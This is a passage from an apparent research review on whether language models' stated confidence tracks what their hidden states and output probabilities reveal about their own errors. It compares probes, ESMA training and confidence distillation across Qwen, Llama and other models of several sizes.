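Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the yes-or-no answers contain no information about correctness. If scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. The third column below uses this conversion, and the last two columns use the model's probability of saying yes.

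| Qwen2.5 model | d′, untrained | AUROC implied by yes/no, untrained | AUROC of yes probability, untrained | d′, trained | AUROC of yes probability, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 3B | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 7B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 14B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The untrained models' yes-or-no answers improve greatly with size, but the probabilities behind them improve much less. The answers lose much of the information in the probabilities at 1.5B, but little or none at 7B and above. In the logic test with Qwen3-0.6B, the loss came from a shifted threshold that made every answer YES. A shifted threshold can't fully explain the loss here, because the 1.5B model answered yes only 54% of the time. Its probabilities clustered in the middle, so small fluctuations could easily change its answer.

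After ESMA training, all four sizes have nearly the same d′. The 1.5B model's 0.93 is close to that of much stronger commercial models without ESMA training, GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). Those models answered 85% and 93% of the questions correctly, though, so their errors may be harder to recognize.

### Missing ability or missing training?

For questions like those in the training data, most of the gap seems to come from a lack of training. Model generation can also matter more than size. Before training, Qwen1.5 14B, an older model, had a d′ of only 0.21, about the same as the newer 1.5B model. ESMA raised it to 0.88.

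Park and colleagues tested whether ESMA adds new knowledge or improves a model's access to what it already knows. They taught the 1.5B model facts about fictional events, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. The model's d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. The model had never been trained to say whether it knew these facts, so ESMA must have taught it a more general skill.

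How well a model learns to state its confidence depends on the training examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 and the best of six probes reached 0.837. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The preregistered version of the experiment kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the examples taught high confidence, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.509.

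With the other questions included, it rose to 0.774, which closed about 78% of the original gap to the probe. A control with shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance. The successful version was exploratory and had two drawbacks. The model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%.

Training for calibration alone improves discrimination much less. Park and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts confidence to match accuracy. It cut the 1.5B model's ECE from 0.804 to 0.078 but raised the model's AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.70.

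Models may make confident errors on new subjects because they cannot tell their false beliefs from true ones. If a model's hidden states are the same for a firmly held false belief as for a true one, training it to report confidence cannot teach it to distinguish them. Yax and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although they tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

Size clearly affects how well untrained models answer when asked whether they know something, and it may also affect how far training transfers. On ARC science questions, which require some reasoning, models trained with ESMA on trivia had a d′ of 0.22 at 1.5B, 0.39 at 3B and 0.53 at 7B. On three other sets of factual questions, d′ did not rise with size. Larger models may therefore need less training to report what they know about simple facts, and may apply that training more widely.

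## Internal and stated self-knowledge compared at several sizes

The choice of measure partly determines whether internal self-knowledge improves faster with size than stated self-knowledge. Suppose that, from a small model to a large one, a probe's AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the AUROC of stated confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The table compares these invented numbers on three scales. The last is d′, the bell-curve measure that Park and colleagues used.

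| Scale | Internal | Stated | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 to 0.90 (up 0.10) | 0.60 to 0.75 (up 0.15) | stated |
| Error (1 minus AUROC) | 0.20 to 0.10 (down by half) | 0.40 to 0.25 (down by three-eighths) | internal |
| d′ | 1.19 to 1.81 (up 0.62) | 0.36 to 0.95 (up 0.60) | about equal |

An overseer deciding whether to demand access to hidden states should probably care most about the gap in AUROC. Out of 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe ranks 20 more pairs correctly than stated confidence does in the small model, but only 15 more in the large one. The relative fall in error is more useful for extrapolation, because probe error roughly followed a power law in Wu and Wei's tests. If each error fell by the same proportion again at the next size, the probe's error would be 0.05 and the stated error about 0.16. The gap would narrow to 0.11, even though the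 stated error would be about three times the probe's.

Measuring calibration instead of discrimination can also change the result. In the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied, the probe and the stated probabilities ranked forecasts equally well, but the probe had half the calibration error. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) likewise finds that whether stated confidence or output probabilities look better can depend on the measurement used, even for the same answers.

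### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Wu and Wei's probe results are hard to combine with Shen's results on stated confidence, because the two studies used different questions and the probes read base models, while Shen questioned instruction-tuned ones. Between 0.5B and 14B, the probe's AUROC rose by 0.09 for Qwen2.5 in Wu and Wei's study, while stated confidence improved by 0.15 on TruthfulQA in Shen's. The probe's error fell by 52% and the stated error by 29%, a pattern much like that in the invented figures.

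A fair comparison uses the same questions and answers for the internal and stated signals. It also uses models from one family with the same post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant), because post-training can change both signals. Studies disagree about how. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that instruction tuning worsened the calibration of output probabilities but improved that of stated confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that post-training improved both in Qwen3.

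The models being compared should also have similar accuracy. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, its AUROC has to be estimated from only five errors, and those may be harder to recognize than a weaker model's errors. One solution is to choose questions so that every model gets about the same share right.

The number of labels matters because only the probe needs them. With few labels, a larger model's advantage can come mostly from its probe learning faster, as it did in Wu and Wei's tests.

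### Training both signals

Probes usually predict whether a model's answer is correct better than the model's untrained stated confidence does. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found this in all three of its subject areas. But probes learn from labeled answers, so the comparison is uneven unless researchers also train the stated confidence, which they usually don't.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trains Qwen3-14B to state confidence scores taken from a linear probe on its hidden states, using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The researchers first train the probe to predict whether the model's answers are correct. They then sample answers from the model, replace the confidence stated in each one with the probe's score, and discard examples whose wording no longer fits the new number. Finally, they train the base version of the model on the remaining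 examples. A second version of the method uses the model's success rate on each question instead of the probe's score, so it needs no hidden states.

| Signal | AUROC, MMLU | AUROC, MMLU-Pro | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, untrained | 0.729 | 0.697 | 0.085 |
| Probe | 0.857 | 0.828 | 0.030 |
| Stated, trained on success rates | 0.783 | 0.773 | 0.109 |
| Stated, trained on probe scores | 0.854 | 0.843 | 0.023 |

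Training on probe scores almost eliminated the gap between the probe and the model's stated confidence on MMLU, while training on success rates closed less than half of it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test not used in training, the stated confidence of the model trained on probe scores was slightly better than the probe. But a probe isn't always necessary. On trivia, ConfTuner, which learns from correctness alone, reached an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.928 for training on probe scores.

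The probe's score and the trained model's stated confidence both mostly identify which questions the model can answer. When the probe ranked several answers to the same trivia question, its AUROC was only about 0.65. When the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and stated confidence also stayed high.

The paper's only other model is an 8B model from a different family, so the results can't show how the gap after training changes with size. Park and colleagues trained models from 1.5B to 14B, which all reached nearly the same AUROC. This suggests that training could remove much of the size trend in what models report, but the study did not fit probes for comparison.

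### Agreement between signals in 30 models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, most with between 3B and 14B parameters. On eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar or spotting paraphrases, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers compared with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. On two sets of open-ended questions, they compared stated confidence with semantic entropy from five samples. They measured internal confidence only from the models' outputs, not from hidden states.

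Across individual questions, the correlation between stated confidence and option probability averaged 0.135. The correlation was higher, at 0.48, between their averages for each combination of model, task and prompt. Much of that higher correlation arose because instruction-tuned models had higher values of both. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between averages was practically zero.

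The correlation across questions tended to rise with size in base models, but it stayed flat or fell in instruction-tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how much the scores vary. Small base models mostly gave scores of 8 or 10, while larger ones used more of the scale. Large instruction-tuned models often gave their chosen option a probability close to 1, which left little variation for stated confidence to correlate with. A falling correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models get worse at reporting their confidence.

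A regression on 363 combinations of model, task and prompt controlled for factors such as accuracy and the spread of the scores. The correlation was about 0.011 higher for each extra billion parameters, or roughly 0.12 higher at 14B than at 3B (p = 0.0014). Size had no clear effect on the distance between the two scores (p = 0.87). The correlation result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests, because the 363 combinations come from only 30 models and are not independent. The regression also estimates a single size effect for base and instruction-tuned models, although their trends differ.

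Changing the tone of the prompt had about as large an effect. In three 7B to 8B models, praise such as "Your last answer was perfect" raised average stated confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 and lowered its correlation with option probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism also raised stated confidence.

The correlation between semantic entropy (reversed so that higher means more certain) and stated confidence showed no clear trend with model size. From the 7B to the 13B chat version of Llama 2, it rose from 0.43 to 0.47 on trivia and stayed at 0.06 on questions about a passage. The highest correlation on trivia, 0.59, came from a 3B model.

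The main limitation is that correlation measures whether the two signals agree, not whether either predicts errors. Both could get better at predicting errors while agreeing less. The study is good evidence that stated confidence follows output probabilities only loosely, but it can't show which of the two improves faster.

### Three signals on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues preregistered a comparison of hidden-state probes, stated confidence and agreement among samples in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B, using three sets of factual questions and three of mathematics problems. Their question-only probes learned to predict whether a model's sampled answers would vary more than usual, not whether its answer would be right.

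The table shows averages over the five question sets that gave valid probe results for all three of these instruction-tuned models. The last two columns compare the probe with a classifier that used only the words in the prompt.

| Model | AUROC, probe at best layer | AUROC, words only | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 3B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 7B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

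The probes did not improve with model size, and their lead over the words-only classifier shrank. These leads are somewhat overstated, because each probe's result is the best of 21 layers, measured on about 100 questions. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that probes would become informative at earlier layers in larger models, but the data did not support this.

The researchers compared stated confidence, the probe and agreement among samples on the 842 questions described earlier, after converting each signal to a probability of being correct. The highest possible resolution on these questions is 0.202. Stated confidence reached 16% of that, the probe 25% and agreement among samples 31%. The conversion was done separately for each model and question set, so part of each figure comes from some sets being easier than others. The results combine several model sizes, so they show a gap between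 the probe and stated confidence but not whether it changes with size.

A trend in stated confidence might not hold with a different prompt anyway. Ghosh and colleagues asked models to give their confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, far below the target of 0.60 they had set. Models passed on 27% of the questions for which they stated a confidence of at least 90.

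### Noticing an error without reporting it

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether models notice a mistake in an earlier step of a calculation. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced one earlier answer with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and had the model continue from there. A linear probe learned to distinguish these prompts from correct ones.

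The table gives AUROCs. The output signals are measures such as the average probability of the tokens the model wrote.

| Model | Planted error, probe | Planted error, best output signal | Wrong final answer, same probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

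The probe also detected kinds of error that were missing from its training data, with AUROCs of at least 0.916. But the models' text gave almost no sign that anything was wrong. Without reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 responses. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, with about the same error rate at each.

This is a large difference between hidden states and text, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size. Detection is almost perfect even in the smallest models, and stated confidence is uninformative in all of them, so neither could show much of a trend. The planted error is also part of the prompt, so recognizing it is closer to judging someone else's statement than to knowing whether one's own answer is right.

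The last column is closer to self-knowledge, and Goel and colleagues conclude from it that detecting an error doesn't predict failure. But they trained the probe to find planted errors and tested it only on prompts that contained one. Nearly all of these prompts had high scores, so the scores could do little to distinguish failures from successes. A probe trained on the failures themselves might have done better. There were also few failures to predict. The reported percentages are consistent with about 86 problems per condition, and no model solved more than 31% of the correct versions, so at most about 27 answers could have changed from right to wrong.

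Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 4B hardly changed the probe's accuracy, but the share of correct answers to the altered problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. The responses averaged 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning mode. Some may have been cut off before the model reached an answer, so this result is weak evidence about reasoning.

### Size and quantization in a model that reads images

Ferdous (2026) reports in *Bigger or Cheaper?* that the gap widens with size, but this depends on which small model one uses. The study tested Qwen2-VL, which takes images as well as text, on 100 food photographs, each shown in its original form and with 18 kinds of damage, such as blur or low light. It used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the internal signal and did not use a probe.

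Two of the three versions used 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing the parameters less precisely.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, output probability | AUROC, stated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The gap grows from 0.19 to 0.29 between the two 4-bit models, but shrinks from 0.39 to 0.29 between the 16-bit 2B model and the 4-bit 7B model. Ferdous sensibly compares the 4-bit models to hold precision fixed. But quantization may damage small models more than large ones, in which case some of the apparent benefit of size comes from the larger model tolerating quantization better. Testing the 7B model at 16-bit precision would help settle this.

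The comparison with the 16-bit model is ambiguous in the same way as the invented example. Stated confidence gains more in AUROC (0.13 compared with 0.03), but its error falls by only 30%, while the error of the output probabilities falls by 60%. All of these figures are rough because the 7B model made only about six errors per 100 images and the quantized 2B model gave a usable confidence number only 64% of the time.

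### Does the gap change with size?

The table collects untrained results for which both signals have an AUROC at two sizes.

| Study | Internal signal | Sizes | Internal | Stated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No Answer Needed*, Llama | hidden states | 8B to 70B | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.72 | narrows, 0.22 to 0.08 |
| Sarfati and colleagues, GLM | hidden states | Flash to Air | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.69 | no clear change, 0.10 to 0.09 |
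| Ferdous, 4-bit | output probabilities | 2B to 7B | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.61 to 0.69 | widens, 0.19 to 0.29 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3 | output probabilities | 1.7B to 8B | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.69 to 0.64 | widens, 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | output probabilities | 1.5B to 14B | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.74 | closes, 0.11 to −0.03 |

Neither of the two comparisons that use hidden states isolates the effect of model size. The two Llama models appear to differ in instruction tuning, and the two GLM models belong to different generations. Obeso and colleagues' Llama pair also suggests that the gap narrows. The hidden-state comparisons therefore provide no evidence that the gap widens, but there are too few to rule it out.

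The results for output probabilities are more mixed, and they can't replace results from probes. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, the probe's lead over output probabilities almost disappeared as model size increased from 0.6B to 8B parameters. If output probabilities catch up with probes as models grow, the gap between output probabilities and stated confidence could widen even if the gap between probes and stated confidence stays the same.

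Semantic entropy is different again, since it improved with size less often than stated confidence did in Pandey and colleagues' tests.

Many small models state nearly the same confidence every time, so the AUROC of their stated confidence starts close to 0.5 and has a lot of room to rise. A gap that narrows between 1B and 10B may therefore be weak evidence of what happens beyond 100B.

Tao and colleagues tested the widest range of models, 80 in all, on MMLU-Pro. In Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, both output probabilities and stated numbers improved with size, but the gains leveled off. Their output-probability measure averages over the whole response, including some brief reasoning, so it may be weaker than the probability of the answer alone.

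Another model also judged how much doubt each response expressed. By this measure, some smaller models had higher AUROCs than larger ones, because small models often did not follow the instructions and the judge tended to treat those responses as uncertain. Many of those responses were also wrong, so the score separated right answers from wrong ones even though the model had not expressed any doubt.

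### The strongest models

Anyone with access to a closed model can prompt it to state its confidence, but usually only its developer can read its hidden states. Tao and colleagues left out hidden-state methods for this reason. Terranova and colleagues note that commercial services often withhold output probabilities as well.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports the AUROC of stated confidence, which outsiders can measure, for 33 frontier models, with up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. In Anthropic's 4.5 generation, the AUROC was 0.767 for Haiku, the cheapest model, 0.795 for Sonnet and 0.798 for Opus. Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes. The earlier Opus 4.1 scored 0.708, so the two Opus versions differed more than the three models in the 4.5 generation did.

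These figures can't show whether the gap between stated confidence and internal self-knowledge narrows in larger models. With the same stated results, the gap would narrow if probes on all three 4.5 models had an AUROC of 0.85, but widen if the probes improved from 0.85 for Haiku to 0.95 for Opus.

Open models can partly substitute for closed ones. Tao and colleagues' tests included models with up to 671 billion parameters, and researchers with enough hardware could probe open models of that size. The largest model in the within-family probe comparisons described here has 72 billion parameters. Probing an open model as it processes a closed model's answers may also catch errors, but it can't show how much of the closed model's internal information about its own answers is missing from its stated confidence.
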